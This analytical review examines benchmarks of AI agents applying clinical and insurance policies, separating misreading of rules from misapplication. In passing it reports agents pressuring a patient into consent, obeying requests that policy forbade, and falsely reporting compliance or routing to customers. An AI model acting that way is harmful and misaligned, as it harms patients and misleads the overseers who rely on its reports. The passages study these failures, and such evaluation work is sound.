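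Clinical reasoning is also a broader category than misapplication. It includes not only ignored facts and actions that contradict the agent's own reasoning, but also runs that followed the wrong protocol and, in care management, 337 runs in which the agent obtained a patient's consent improperly. Without those 337, at most 1,746 failures (29.7% of the total) can be misapplications.

The true figure is probably lower, though perhaps not by much. Chen and colleagues list misapplication first among the dominant specific errors, followed by skipped steps at 18.7% and misreading at 13.2%. If the list runs from most to least common, misapplication accounts for between 19% and 30% of failures, making it 1.4 to 2.2 times as common as misreading.

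### How Chen and colleagues assigned the labels

Chen and colleagues automated the labeling because there were nearly 6,000 long logs, too many to read by hand. A program first picked out the clear cases, such as crashes and timeouts. For the remaining runs, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a short summary of what had gone wrong and proposed a category. A second program then searched each summary for certain words. If it found "section", "policy", "wording", "paraphrase" or "literal", it labeled the run a misreading. It used the model's proposed category only when none of its search terms matched.

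This keyword search is a crude way to separate the two errors. The summary "The agent quoted section 4.2 correctly but counted a canceled appointment as therapy" describes a misapplication, but the search would label it a misreading because it contains the word "section". The search would miss the misreading in "The agent thought the patient had to meet both thresholds", which contains none of the keywords. The paper's write-up of the patient with kidney failure, who agreed to a care program only after repeated pressure, describes the agent as doing something "the policy forbids". The search would have labelled that case a misreading, but Chen and colleagues treat it as one of clinical reasoning.

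Labelling a misapplication as a misreading is probably the more common mistake, because it is hard to describe how an agent misapplied a coverage policy without using the word "policy". If so, misapplications outnumber misreadings by more than the published counts show. In utilization review, if a quarter of the 303 misreadings were really misapplications, the ratio of misapplications to misreadings would rise from 1.9 to 2.8. But if a quarter of the 568 clinical-reasoning failures were really misreadings, misreadings would outnumber misapplications by 445 to 426.

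Some runs labelled as misreadings may involve rules the agent never read, since these runs opened on average only 18.5% of the policies their tasks required. The misapplication label is also weak, because it partly served as a default. The model first flagged 136 runs as possible hallucinations. A second check confirmed 48, and the other 88 were relabelled as either improper consent or misapplication.

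The 5,886 failures are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all come from the same 75 tasks. Every run on 17 of those tasks failed, which accounts for 1,530 failures, or 26% of the total. Nine of the 17 are prior-authorization tasks whose scoring requires a particular set of documents that none of the 30 combinations submitted. A single obstacle in such a task can add as many as 90 failures to the count. Weaker agents also contribute more failures, so the totals reflect the mix of agents more than the performance of the best one. Grok 4.3 in OpenClaw failed 224 of its 225 runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code failed 162.

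An inexpensive check would make these counts much more useful. Two clinicians could use the full logs to relabel a random sample of 200 runs now labelled as misreading or clinical reasoning. This would show how often the word search mislabels a run, and in which direction.

### What clinicians flagged in CliniCARE-Bench

CliniCARE-Bench has far fewer labeled errors, but clinicians labeled them. The errors come from the three models that produced the answer key, not from the 16 systems on the leaderboard. Clinicians rated each model's report on a case as sound or as containing a minor or major error, and tagged the type of error. They rated 73% of 225 reports sound in one sample and 81% of 150 in another, leaving about 60 and 30 reports with errors.

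"Misapplied criteria" was the most common tag in both samples, accounting for 38% of tags in the larger one and 53% in the smaller. "Missed evidence" made up 24% in both. With so few faulty reports, the gap between 38% and 53% could easily be due to chance.

The clinicians had tags for misapplied criteria, errors of timing or attribution, unsupported inference and incorrect abstention, but none for misreading a rule. A clinician who saw that a model had read "or" as "and" would most likely have chosen "misapplied criteria", so that tag probably covers both misreading and misapplication.

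The three models had the full decision rules in front of them, which resembles the substitution test with the correct rule supplied. Clear rules should leave less room for misreading, so most of the "misapplied criteria" were probably misapplications rather than misreadings. The clinicians saw only the models' reports, so the real share of missed evidence may be higher than 24%.

Chatrath and colleagues concluded that the models' main weakness was applying the decision rules rather than finding the evidence. The tags support that conclusion for capable models that are given good rules. The 16 tested systems had to find the rules themselves, so their mix of errors may be different.

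### Correct verdicts reached by forbidden shortcuts

CliniCARE-Bench also audits correct decisions, using a score called defect-free accuracy that counts only correct verdicts reached without a forbidden shortcut. Each audit question has three to eight forbidden shortcuts, such as treating the time a doctor ordered a procedure as the time it took place. A model checks each agent's report and log for these shortcuts, and a single one disqualifies the run.

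The loss ranges from 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points across systems. GPT-5.5's score fell from 76.1% to 71.3%, so about one in 16 of its correct verdicts involved a forbidden shortcut. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 72.7% to 57.9%, so about one in five of its correct verdicts did. The two are 3.4 points apart on ordinary accuracy, so a buyer who looked only at that figure might well choose between them on price.

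Of the 200 decisions in the sample, 150 were correct. At these rates, between 9 and 30 of these correct decisions would have followed a faulty investigation. The upper figure equals the number of misapplications among the wrong decisions. These cases matter because a shortcut that happens to work for one patient may fail for another.

Defect-free accuracy doesn't show which error the agent made. Ruling out an infection when nobody has tested for it could mean that the agent failed to check for the test, or that it noticed the gap and drew the wrong conclusion. The measure also penalizes only forbidden steps, not missing ones. For the confused patient with cirrhosis, the right verdict was that the data were lacking, and only three of the 16 systems reached it. Those three documented none of the steps that the clinicians required, but they took no forbidden steps, so their verdicts would count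 as defect-free. Chatrath and colleagues catch such cases with a separate process score, which gives credit for required steps and subtracts points for forbidden ones. It ranged from 56.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 82.0% for Claude Opus 5.

False alarms by the grader could also account for part of the gap. With five prohibitions per question, a grader that wrongly flagged each one 1.3% of the time would produce GPT-5.5's entire loss. The comparison between systems is more reliable because the same grader assessed them all. For false alarms to explain Gemini's loss too, the grader would have to make more than three times as many about Gemini as about GPT-5.5.

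### How reliable are model judges?

Both benchmarks use language models as graders, and the choice of grader can change the results. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge whether runs passed. A healthcare worker who checked nine runs agreed with it on 66 of 69 decisions and on eight of the nine outcomes. But when GLM-5.2, a model from another developer, regraded three of the combinations, the success rate of the leader, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, fell from 28.0% to 21.8%, while GPT-5.5's stayed at 20.9%, reducing the lead from 7.1 percentage points to 0.9.

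The two models had agreed on 89% of individual decisions, but a run passes only if the judge accepts every item, so a few disagreements can change many outcomes. These checks also cover only whether a run passed, not whether the program chose the right label for a failure, which is harder to determine.

Gumus similarly found that two judges from different model families agreed on 94% of decisions about literature-search answers, but that most of their disagreement concerned one item, a penalty for citing an irrelevant source. That item alone was enough to change the agents' ranking. Researchers should therefore report agreement separately for each label, because two reviewers could agree almost perfectly about timeouts and crashes, and hardly at all about misreading versus misapplication, and still have high overall agreement.

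Before grading any real answers, Gumus also tested the judge on empty ones, which should have met none of the criteria. For 14 of 30 questions, the judge treated the empty answer as a refusal to answer, so Gumus reworded the criterion. A similar control would work well for error labels. Reviewers who use a model to label errors could test it on runs that contain no error and on runs in which they have planted a misreading or misapplication.

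### Other ways of sorting the errors

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 tasks based on real consultations between primary-care doctors and specialists. An agent might have to review a patient's record, decide on treatment, order it and write a note. Each task has several checkpoints, 670 in all, and Liu and colleagues sorted the failed checkpoints by what they tested. On average, 50.4% of failed checkpoints tested clinical reasoning, 18.8% tested whether the agent carried out an action, 18.4% tested documentation and 12.4% tested data retrieval.

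The 50.4% is the share of failures that occurred at reasoning checkpoints, not a rate of misapplication. A checkpoint shows where the agent failed but not why. For example, an agent that never found a lab result may then fail a reasoning checkpoint that depends on it. The share also depends on how many checkpoints test reasoning. If half of them did, one would expect about half of the failures to occur there even if reasoning were no harder than anything else. Most of these tasks also rely on doctors' general knowledge instead of a governing document, so there is little for the agent to misread.

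In a closer analysis of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, most reasoning failures were omissions. The agent had the right general idea but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Outright wrong conclusions were rare. Some of these omissions would not change a coverage decision, which is often a yes or no, but overlooking an exception could reverse it.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Elicitation with Large Language Models for Interpretable Cancer Stage Identification*, come closer to separating a wrong rule from a wrong application. Their models read pathology reports on breast tumors and assigned a T stage, which depends mainly on size. A tumor of more than 2 cm and up to 5 cm is T2, and a larger one is T3. A tumor that has spread to the skin or chest wall is T4. Lee and colleagues compared pairs of prompting methods and reviewed by hand the errors that one method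 made and the other did not. Added together, their results cover 208 errors:

| Cause | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in comparing or adding numbers | 115 | 55% |
| Missed or misread fact in the report | 43 | 21% |
| Wrong staging rule | 28 | 13% |
| Other faulty inference | 16 | 8% |
| Problem with the answer key or the report | 6 | 3% |

If the numerical mistakes and the other faulty inferences count as misapplications, they outnumber wrong rules by 131 to 28. In one typical case, the model quoted the T2 size range correctly, then classified a 5.2 cm tumor as T2 even though it falls outside that range.

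Even hand labeling leaves doubtful cases. One model, staging a 5.5 cm tumor, wrote that T3 covers tumors over 5 cm and also tumors of any size that have grown into the chest wall or skin. It then rejected T3 because the report mentioned no such growth. Lee and colleagues attributed the error to a wrong rule, since the model had in effect turned "or" into "and". But the model had just stated the two conditions as alternatives, so a reviewer could also call this a misapplication. Such cases are too few to change the overall pattern.

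A bigger limitation is that the 208 errors come from an older model, Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model released in 2023. Current models seldom misjudge 5.2 as less than 5. The study's categories, especially the one for faulty answer keys, are now more useful than its percentages.

### What happens when the rule stays the same

Errors are hard to compare across tasks because harder tasks usually involve more obscure rules as well as more difficult judgments. In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) got around this by writing several questions that rely on the same knowledge. They started from Korean exam questions in fields such as law, accounting and medicine. The easiest version makes it plain how the rule fits the case. In the middle version, the model has to judge whether the case meets the rule's condition. In the hardest, two or more rules could apply and the model has to decide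 which one governs.

Kim and colleagues distinguished knowledge failures, in which a model recalls a rule incorrectly or never considers it, from application failures, in which it has the right rule but misjudges a condition or an exception. GPT-5.4 assigned the labels. For three Korean models on 30 matched sets of questions, application failures rose from 37.3% of errors on the easiest version to 60.0% on the middle one and 76.9% on the hardest. Knowledge failures fell from 41.8% to 14.3%. All three versions required the same knowledge, so the increase must come largely from the difficulty of applying it.

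They then gave eight models the relevant facts along with each question, which amounts to a substitution test. On the middle version, all but the weakest model now got at least 83.3% right. The models still missed many more questions on the hardest version, where accuracy ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%. Adding an explanation of how the rules relate to each other, such as which is the general principle and which the exception, raised every model's score on the hardest version by a further 2.9 to 15.3 points.

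This is the strongest evidence so far that misapplication can persist when the model has the right rule, but it has limits as a guide to clinical agents. These models answered from memory, so a knowledge failure means recalling a rule wrongly rather than misreading one. The questions supplied all the case facts, so the models had no record to search. Kim and colleagues also kept only questions that a small model, GPT-5 nano, had answered wrongly, which makes the set harder than an ordinary mix of cases. The rising share of application failures matters more than any single percentage.

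It also suggests that the balance between misreading and misapplication depends on the document. The lung-screening criteria contain only a handful of numbers and one "or", so an agent checking patients against them has few hard judgments to make. A hospital protocol with overlapping exceptions is more like the hardest questions, and most errors there would probably be misapplications.

### Newer models and one human worker

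Kim and colleagues tested newer models than either clinical benchmark did, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. On the hardest exam questions, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 92.3% with no help, missing about 16 of 209. Some of those errors may come from flawed questions. No model scored above 94.3% after receiving the relevant facts, so the facts can have added at most two points to GPT-6.1 Sol's score, and missing knowledge explains very little for a model this strong.

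As models improve, one type of error can become a larger share of all errors without becoming more frequent. In PhysicianBench, clinical reasoning made up 42.5% of GPT-5.5's failed checkpoints and 58.3% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's. Documentation made up a larger share of GPT-5.5's failures than of DeepSeek's, but that doesn't mean GPT-5.5 is worse at documentation. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger agents write fuller notes, which gives graders more to find fault with. Comparisons between versions of an agent should report the number of each error per 100 decisions as well as its share of the errors.

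Comparing agents with skilled people would help show which errors come from the agents and which from the tasks, but there is very little data. The one healthcare worker tested on χ-Bench completed 13 of 15 tasks (87%, with a 95% interval of 62% to 96%). Even the bottom of that range is far above the best agent's 28.0%. The worker completed all five prior-authorization tasks, including two that involved returning a request for more documents and one that involved gathering more evidence. Agents completed about 2% of tasks of these types.

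The worker made two policy errors, one in utilization review and one in care management, and two errors by one person can't establish a pattern. But if other skilled workers also made errors with the same policies, the policies' writers would be partly to blame for the agents' misreadings. Chen and colleagues could test this by giving those two tasks to several more people.

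## Finding and reading the governing document: how misreading arises

An agent can get a rule wrong in several ways before it assesses the patient. It may never open the governing document, open an old version, or stop after the first of several documents that apply. It may answer from memory. Even with the right page open, it may overlook an exception or read "or" as "and". Some of these are not strictly misreadings, because the agent accurately reads what it has. But supplying the correct rule should fix any of them, so the substitution test doesn't distinguish between them. The log often shows which one occurred, and this matters to whoever has to fix the agent, because a better search tool won't help an agent that found the right page and misread it.

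### Did the agents open the policies?

Chen and colleagues argue that agents in χ-Bench misread the policies because they had hardly looked at them. For each run, they calculated "policy-read recall", the share of the policies on the task's answer key that the agent opened or searched. It averaged 29.3% across all runs, 18.5% in runs labeled as misreadings, and 44.0% in clinical-reasoning failures. They conclude that agents in the misreading runs skipped the policy, while those in the clinical-reasoning failures read it but applied it wrongly.

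The comparison is much weaker than it looks, because recall varies enormously between the benchmark's three domains:

| Domain | Recall in passed runs | Recall in failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Utilization review | 26.3% | 21.0% |
| Care management | 82.3% | 62.9% |

The prior-authorization figures are so low because the answer key identifies rules by codes for points in a decision tree, and these codes rarely appear in what the agents open. Agents passed 298 prior-authorization runs with an average recall of 2.5%, so the measure misses most of the reading that matters there.

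Misreadings and clinical-reasoning failures also occur in different domains. Nearly half of the misreadings (362 of 778) come from prior authorization, where recall is close to zero for everyone. Half of the clinical-reasoning failures (1,052 of 2,083) come from care management, where it is high for everyone. Suppose the type of error had nothing to do with reading, and every failed run simply had the average recall for failed runs in its domain. The expected figures would be:

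- Misreading: (362 × 1.5% + 303 × 21.0% + 113 × 62.9%) ÷ 778 = 18.0%
- Clinical reasoning: (463 × 1.5% + 568 × 21.0% + 1,052 × 62.9%) ÷ 2,083 = 37.8%

The mix of domains alone therefore predicts a gap of 19.8 percentage points, more than three-quarters of the 25.5 points that Chen and colleagues found. The same calculation works for the other common types of failure:

| Type of failure | Reported recall | Recall predicted from domain mix |
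|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 44.0% | 37.8% |
| Unfinished workflow | 24.9% | 26.5% |
| Timed out, looped or refused | 22.6% | 26.2% |
| Misread criterion | 18.5% | 18.0% |
| Tool-use error | 14.0% | 26.3% |

Agents that misread a criterion had opened about as many of the required policies as agents in other failed runs in the same domains. Agents that made tool-use errors had opened fewer. Many of their runs ended abruptly after one malformed tool call, so they had less chance to read anything. In the clinical-reasoning failures, agents read about six points more than predicted, which fits the idea that they had the rule and applied it wrongly.

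This does not prove that skipping a policy is harmless. In every domain, the runs that passed opened more of the required policies than the runs that failed. Average recall also correlated with success rate (0.77) across the 30 combinations of harness and model. But a stronger model may both read more and judge better, and a run that stalls early has less time to read. To test the claim properly, Chen and colleagues would need to compare misreadings with clinical-reasoning failures within each domain, using more reliable labels, since a keyword search assigned many of the current ones.

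Recall is a rough measure because it counts a file as read if a single search touches it, and because an agent may learn the same rule from a document that isn't on the list. *When Retrieval Metrics Mislead* (2026), a study of agents that must follow policies over long tasks, found that counting only exact matches with the designated rule can understate how useful the retrieved text is. That study used short rule statements instead of real policy documents, so its finding may not hold for them. Still, even the successful utilization-review runs in χ-Bench opened only about a quarter of the listed policies.

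### The wrong version, or the wrong country's edition

An agent can easily come across and open an old version of a document in ordinary working files, such as Medicare's superseded lung-screening criteria. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 65 office tasks, 15 of them in medical billing, each governed by a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. In two tasks, the files include a superseded copy of the handbook. In some others, the newest rule is outside the handbook, for example in an email from its author, so an agent that follows only the handbook gets the task wrong.

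Agents can cope with old versions of a document if they are clearly dated. In *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), seven models used a company's own documents to prepare agents to handle its support tickets. Adding draft pages with visible dates did not reduce accuracy on the 67 tickets. The collection was small enough for the models to read every file, and most models discarded the outdated pages before the agents started work.

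The agents' accuracy fell by a median of 15 percentage points after the clauses that decided certain tickets were deleted from the current documents. One deleted clause named the team responsible for exporting audit logs. Without it, an agent should have left the team field alone or handed the ticket to a person. Agents prepared by six of the seven models failed all of these tickets. They sent the requests to a team that appeared only in a note marked as no longer applicable, and told the customer that the request was on its way. An insurer could create the same gap by withdrawing its policy on a scan before publishing a new one. The agent should then defer, but it may well apply the withdrawn policy.

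A current document can also be wrong for the place where it is used. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, built patient scenarios from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors that has separate US and international editions. Their tests include 731 scenarios where the two editions' recommendations differ and 630 that depend on recent updates. They graded the management plans that Google's Gemini models wrote for these patients.

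Letting the models search the web raised adherence to the guidance by only 0.8 percentage points on the main set of scenarios, but by 4.2 points on international guidance and 4.6 on newly updated guidance. The most likely reason is that the models already remembered most of the standard US advice but were less sure of foreign or new guidance. Even with web search, they followed the guidance much less closely than models that were given the right guideline directly, so a large part of the difficulty was finding it.

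Bergamaschi and colleagues also found that models had more trouble finding the right guidance when a patient's symptoms could fit many conditions. The search is easier for an insurer's agent because the request names the service. An agent auditing a hospital record may first have to work out what was wrong with the patient before it can identify which protocol applied.

### Using only some of the documents that apply

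Several documents may govern one case, and they may conflict. For example, doctors use eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, to help decide whether a patient can take the diabetes drug metformin. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) describes two guideline rules, one that prohibits metformin below an eGFR of 30 and another that advises against it below 45. If a patient has an eGFR of 38, an agent that has read only the first rule will see no objection to the drug.

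Opening both documents may not be enough either. The study found 115 pairs of recommendations that conflict in this way, along with many conflicts of other kinds. Language models asked to detect such conflicts found at most about 18% of them. An agent that reads both rules may therefore use whichever it read last without noticing that they conflict.

CliniCARE-Bench measures how completely agents use the documents that apply. Each audit question has between one and four governing documents, and an agent must cite the document and line numbers behind each statement about policy. Chatrath and colleagues checked these citations in four ways. The table gives the lowest and highest of the 16 systems on each measure:

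| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Citations that point to a real passage | 95.4% (DeepSeek V4 Flash) | 100% (five systems) |
| Citations whose passage supports the claim | 46.7% (Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash) | 81.4% (GPT-5.6 Luna) |
| Cited documents that do govern the case | 76.4% (Claude Opus 5) | 89.9% (Qwen 3.7 Plus) |
| Governing documents that the report cites | 40.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 70.3% (Claude Opus 5) |

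Invented references are now fairly rare, although Gemini 3.5 Flash produced 303 citations that matched no real document, compared with none for GPT-5.5. Omissions are a larger problem, because the agents usually cite documents that apply but leave out many others that also apply. Claude Opus 5 cited the applicable documents most completely, but it also had the highest share of citations to documents that did not govern the case.

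An agent gets credit only for documents it cites, and a report with no policy citations scores zero, so the agents may have read more of the governing documents than the bottom row suggests. The support figures are probably a little low as well, because the grading models sometimes rejected nearly word-for-word citations.

Even so, a cited passage can be real and still not support the claim. For the two weakest systems on this measure, the passage supported the claim less than half the time. Well-supported citations don't guarantee correct verdicts either. GPT-5.6 Luna had the best-supported citations but got only 66.8% of verdicts right. Claude Opus 5 got 75.6% right, although only 56.4% of its citations supported the claim. One plausible explanation is that a strong model often answers from a rule it learned in training, then attaches a passage on roughly the right subject.

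### Remembered rules

Answering from memory works well only when the text matches what the model remembers. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave language models passages that either agreed with what the models had learned in training or contradicted it. On questions the models were supposed to answer from the passage, every model did worse when the passage contradicted its training.

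The passage also influenced answers when the task called for remembered knowledge and the passage was only a distraction, though less so if it was implausible. If implausible text also has less influence when a model is supposed to follow it, an agent is most likely to override an insurer's most unusual rules. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may follow the text more closely.

Medical guidance changes often enough that relying on an outdated version is a practical risk. In 2025 the European Association of Urology removed its recommendations for the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan from its guideline on urothelial cancer, which affects the lining of the bladder and urinary tract. The drug had lost its US approval for that use. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) lists this case as an example of superseded guidance. A model that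 learned mostly from earlier text could still recommend the drug and cite evidence that was sound at the time, which would make the mistake harder for a reviewer to notice.

Panavas and colleagues designed their handbooks to penalize this shortcut. They started from ten documents written by experts and changed the details for each task, so that knowing the usual policy would not help. For example, a lab result might stay valid for six months in one version and twelve in another, so a nine-month-old result would be valid only under the second.

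The best of 30 configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, met every requirement in only 36.2% of runs. Remembered rules probably don't explain many of the failures. In those that Panavas and colleagues describe as most typical, agents obeyed requests that the handbook did not allow, ran a required check and then ignored the result, lost the details of rules during long tasks, or reported compliance that they had not achieved. The companies were also fictional, so the models could remember only general industry practice. A model has probably seen a great deal about KDIGO's kidney criteria or Medicare's coverage rules, so its memory of those may compete more strongly with the text.

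*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) helps separate memory from reading by varying what the model is given. In one condition, the model receives only the clinical topic and must recall the current recommendation. In another, it also gets the earlier recommendation and its year. In the last, it gets evidence from the updated guideline as well, but not the new recommendation. A model that still repeats the old advice in this last condition has failed to use the evidence. The error may not be one of reading, however, because the model could have read the evidence accurately and drawn the wrong conclusion.

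A tester can check an agent that works from written policies more directly by changing one number in the policy and running the case again. If the lung-screening policy now requires 25 pack-years instead of 20, a patient with 22 should no longer qualify. An agent that still approves the scan and explains that the patient meets the 20 pack-year minimum is not using the document.

### Rules split across pages

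A search tool often returns only part of a document. Suppose a hospital protocol gives the creatinine thresholds for kidney injury on one page and excludes dialysis patients on another. An agent that searches for "creatinine" may find the thresholds, quote them correctly and never see the exclusion. Similarly, if the thresholds refer to a "baseline" and the agent has not seen the definition, it has to guess which value that means, and the value at admission is an obvious guess.

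Real handbooks are full of such links. In the documents that Panavas and colleagues used, a procedure in section 12 may depend on an authority defined in section 4, a deadline in section 9 and a template in section 18. An agent has to notice each reference, find the section it points to and bring the information back.

*Context2Agent Bench* tested this by splitting rules across several pages. Splitting the rules lowered scores much less than deleting the decisive clauses, but the models in that test could read all of the company's documents. χ-Bench's handbook has 1,290 documents, far more than an agent can read for one case. If a search returns the page with the rule but not the page with the exception, the agent lacks the exception just as if someone had deleted it. In a large library, splitting a rule may therefore lower scores by closer to the 15 points that agents lost when clauses were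 missing.

### Omitted rules and reversed exceptions

A model that has found the whole rule can still misread its wording. In *RuleWeaver*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well models handle rules with complicated wording. They took simple if-then rules from contracts, government reports, how-to guides and book summaries, then used a model to add conditions, negations, exceptions and conflicts, which lengthened the average rule from 18 words to 71. Each of 11 models received a scenario, a question and a list of 200 such rules, five of which it needed to answer.

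In 72.2% of answers, the model left out at least one of the five. One question concerned what a plan owed in premiums and corrective funding. The model applied several rules about the plan's exposure but omitted the rule that turned those findings into definite obligations, so it described the payments as possibly due later. A coverage agent could make a similar mistake by judging every criterion correctly but overlooking the roll-up rule.

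On average, models both cited and correctly applied each type of rule less than half the time. Rules with exceptions were the hardest, at 34.6%, and rules with negations were nearly as hard, at about 36%. Rules containing a conflict were the easiest, at 42.7%. These differences are modest, and most rules combined several kinds of complication, so the figures do not isolate the effect of an exception.

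In one case, the model read an exception backwards. Under the rule, unpaid fees earned interest unless the parties had a written forbearance agreement, in which a creditor agrees to hold off on collecting a debt. The parties had only an email promising to draft one, so the fees should have earned interest. The model recognized that there was no written agreement but concluded that its absence stopped the interest.

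The model misread the rule as requiring a written agreement for interest. If it had instead accepted the email as a written agreement, it would have reached the same answer by misapplying the rule. In the kidney audit, the equivalent misreading would be to take "these thresholds apply unless the patient is on dialysis" as "these thresholds apply only if the patient is on dialysis". The agent would then refuse to settle almost every ordinary case.

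RuleWeaver probably understates how well models would do at clinical work. Yu and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning modes wherever they could, whereas an agent can normally reason before answering and reread the text. The rules are also more convoluted than most coverage criteria, and none of the four sources is a collection of medical policies. The results are more useful for showing which mistakes to look for than for estimating how often a clinical agent will make them.

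They also provide little evidence about confusing "and" with "or". Yu and colleagues recorded which logical connective joined each addition to its rule, but they reported scores only by type of complication. The evidence for this error in medicine is still mostly individual cases, such as the model that treated two alternative conditions for a T3 tumor as if both were required. An easy-to-build direct test could give models pairs of coverage policies that differ only in whether "and" or "or" joins two conditions, together with patients who meet exactly one of them.

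### Long documents

More text gives an agent more opportunities to miss the part it needs. In RuleWeaver, MiniMax M2.7 cited 84.8% of the relevant rules when it received only those five, but 58.5% when they were among 200. The two other models Yu and colleagues tested this way also did worse overall with the longer list. Length was only part of the problem, since MiniMax omitted about 15% of the relevant rules even when it received no others.

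The best medical evidence comes from Bergamaschi and colleagues, who gave Gemini models either a full BMJ Best Practice article on a condition or a condensed extract. The models consistently followed the guidance better when given the extract, although the full article also contained it. The extracts were also more neatly structured, which may explain some of the benefit.

*Context2Agent Bench* seems to contradict this, because adding dozens of unrelated company documents did not lower accuracy. The kind of extra text may explain the difference. An agent can easily discard a document about something else. But an article on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, recommends an electric shock to restore the rhythm in an unstable patient, and drugs to control the heart rate and prevent clots in a stable one. Both recommendations concern the right disease, so the model has to work out which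 applies to this patient. If so, an insurer should worry less about how many policies it has than about how many of them are similar.

Length can also cause errors after the agent has read a rule correctly. An average task in HANDBOOK.md takes about 17 reasoning steps and 30 tool calls, and Panavas and colleagues found that agents lost rule details along the way. An agent might read at the start that a lab result is valid for six months and later treat a nine-month-old result as current. A log showing that the agent opened the right page therefore doesn't prove that it still had the rule right when it decided. The study did not compare long handbooks with short ones, so its low scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from length.

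Lack of context space is probably not the main reason agents misread the handbook. The median handbook is about 15,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), which current models can easily handle. χ-Bench offers a rough comparison from sessions in which agents worked through 25 cases in a row. On prior authorization, Codex with GPT-5.5 filled its context, and the harness condensed the earlier text about five times per session. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 had much more room and never condensed anything. Both completed 8% of the cases. Most failures in those sessions were cases the agents never finished, so they are weak evidence about misreading, but the extra room was clearly not enough to fix the low completion rate.

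## Applying a correctly read rule to the record: how misapplication arises

An agent with the right rule still has to pick the facts that matter, decide what they show, check that the rule covers this patient, and turn the result into a decision. It can make a mistake at any of these steps.

Most published explanations of these errors come from reading agents' reports and logs afterwards, which can show where a judgment went wrong but rarely why. A few studies provide better evidence about causes because researchers changed something, such as an instruction, and measured whether the error became rarer.

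### The wrong 48 hours

In CliniCARE-Bench's kidney audit, the 48 hours begin when the CT scan takes place. Hospital records also show when the doctor ordered the scan, which may be much earlier. In an invented example, a patient's baseline creatinine is 1.0 mg/dL, so a reading of 1.3 counts as an injury. The doctor orders the scan at 8 a.m. on Monday, but it takes place at 2 a.m. on Tuesday. Creatinine is 1.0 at noon on Tuesday, 1.1 at 6 a.m. on Wednesday and 1.4 at 6 p.m. on Wednesday.

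The window runs until 2 a.m. on Thursday, so it includes the 1.4 reading and the answer is Yes. An agent that counts from the time of the order ends the window at 8 a.m. on Wednesday and leaves out the 1.4. It still has the two normal readings that the audit requires for a No, so its report looks complete. The audit's rules tell reviewers to confirm the scan time in the radiology report where possible. If the scan time can't be determined from the record, the right verdict is that there isn't enough data.

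Searching the record does not seem to be the main difficulty, although an agent could make this mistake because it never looked up the scan time. Chatrath and colleagues measured what share of the required sources in the record each system searched, and what share of the required findings its reports covered. Kimi K2.7 Code searched the most sources (90.0%), but its reports covered only 76.7% of the findings and it got 66.5% of verdicts right. Claude Opus 5 searched slightly fewer (85.2%), but its reports covered 84.3% of the findings and it got 75.6% of verdicts right.

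Chatrath and colleagues also checked whether the evidence cited for each clinical claim supported it. Among the claims that failed, the evidence could not confirm three to five times as many as it contradicted. The agents seldom misreported what they had found, and more often claimed something the evidence did not establish.

### The fluid nobody sampled

The patient with cirrhosis is an example. Hepatic encephalopathy is the confusion that sets in when a failing liver lets toxins build up. An episode almost always has a trigger, and doctors treat the episode by treating the trigger. The audit question is therefore whether the record contains a trigger and whether the hospital checked the other likely ones.

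According to Chatrath and colleagues, the agents found real evidence of a trigger: abnormal electrolytes, kidney injury and a lapse in the drug that removes the toxins. But nobody had drawn off a sample of the fluid in the patient's abdomen to test it for infection, so the reference verdict is that the data are lacking. The 16 systems answered as follows:

| Verdict | Systems | Stated confidence | Declared infection excluded |
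|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 12 | 78% to 100% | 7 |
| No | 1 | 88% | 0 |
| Lack of data (correct) | 3 | 0%, 50% and 95% | 0 |

The seven systems that declared infection excluded relied on blood cultures, urine cultures and a chest X-ray. A patient can have infected abdominal fluid even when all three are clear, because they test other parts of the body. Nobody had tested the fluid, but the seven systems accepted this weaker evidence instead and treated the missing test as if it had come back negative. They were Claude Sonnet 5, all three Gemini models and three of the six open-weight models.

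The other five systems that answered Yes accepted the trigger they had found without claiming to have ruled out infection, the more dangerous trigger, or confirming that anyone had tested for it. None of the 16 systems documented that check.

GPT-5.6 Sol was the only system to answer No and the only one to flag that a key possibility had not been investigated. Chatrath and colleagues conclude that it reasoned soundly but chose the wrong label. It may instead have misunderstood what "No" meant, because the agents received the question without the full rules linking each situation to a verdict. Part of the question is whether the hospital checked the likely triggers, and "No, it did not" is a natural answer to that part. An agent that wrongly thought the question was only about whether a trigger was present would still have given the correct answer, Yes.

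Rerunning the case with the full rules supplied would help distinguish these possibilities. Without that rerun, the case shows that most of the agents overlooked or discounted a missing test, but it does not show that all 13 wrong verdicts were misapplications.

### Too many verdicts, and too many deferrals

Chatrath and colleagues call a definite verdict on a case that requires deferral "over-commitment", and deferral when the record settles the question "over-abstention". Over-commitment ranged from 21.3% of the relevant cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 55.3% for MiniMax M3, while over-abstention ranged from 7.3% to 16.5%. Every system also had a higher rate of over-commitment than of over-abstention on the smaller set of 148 cases, more than a third of which required deferral.

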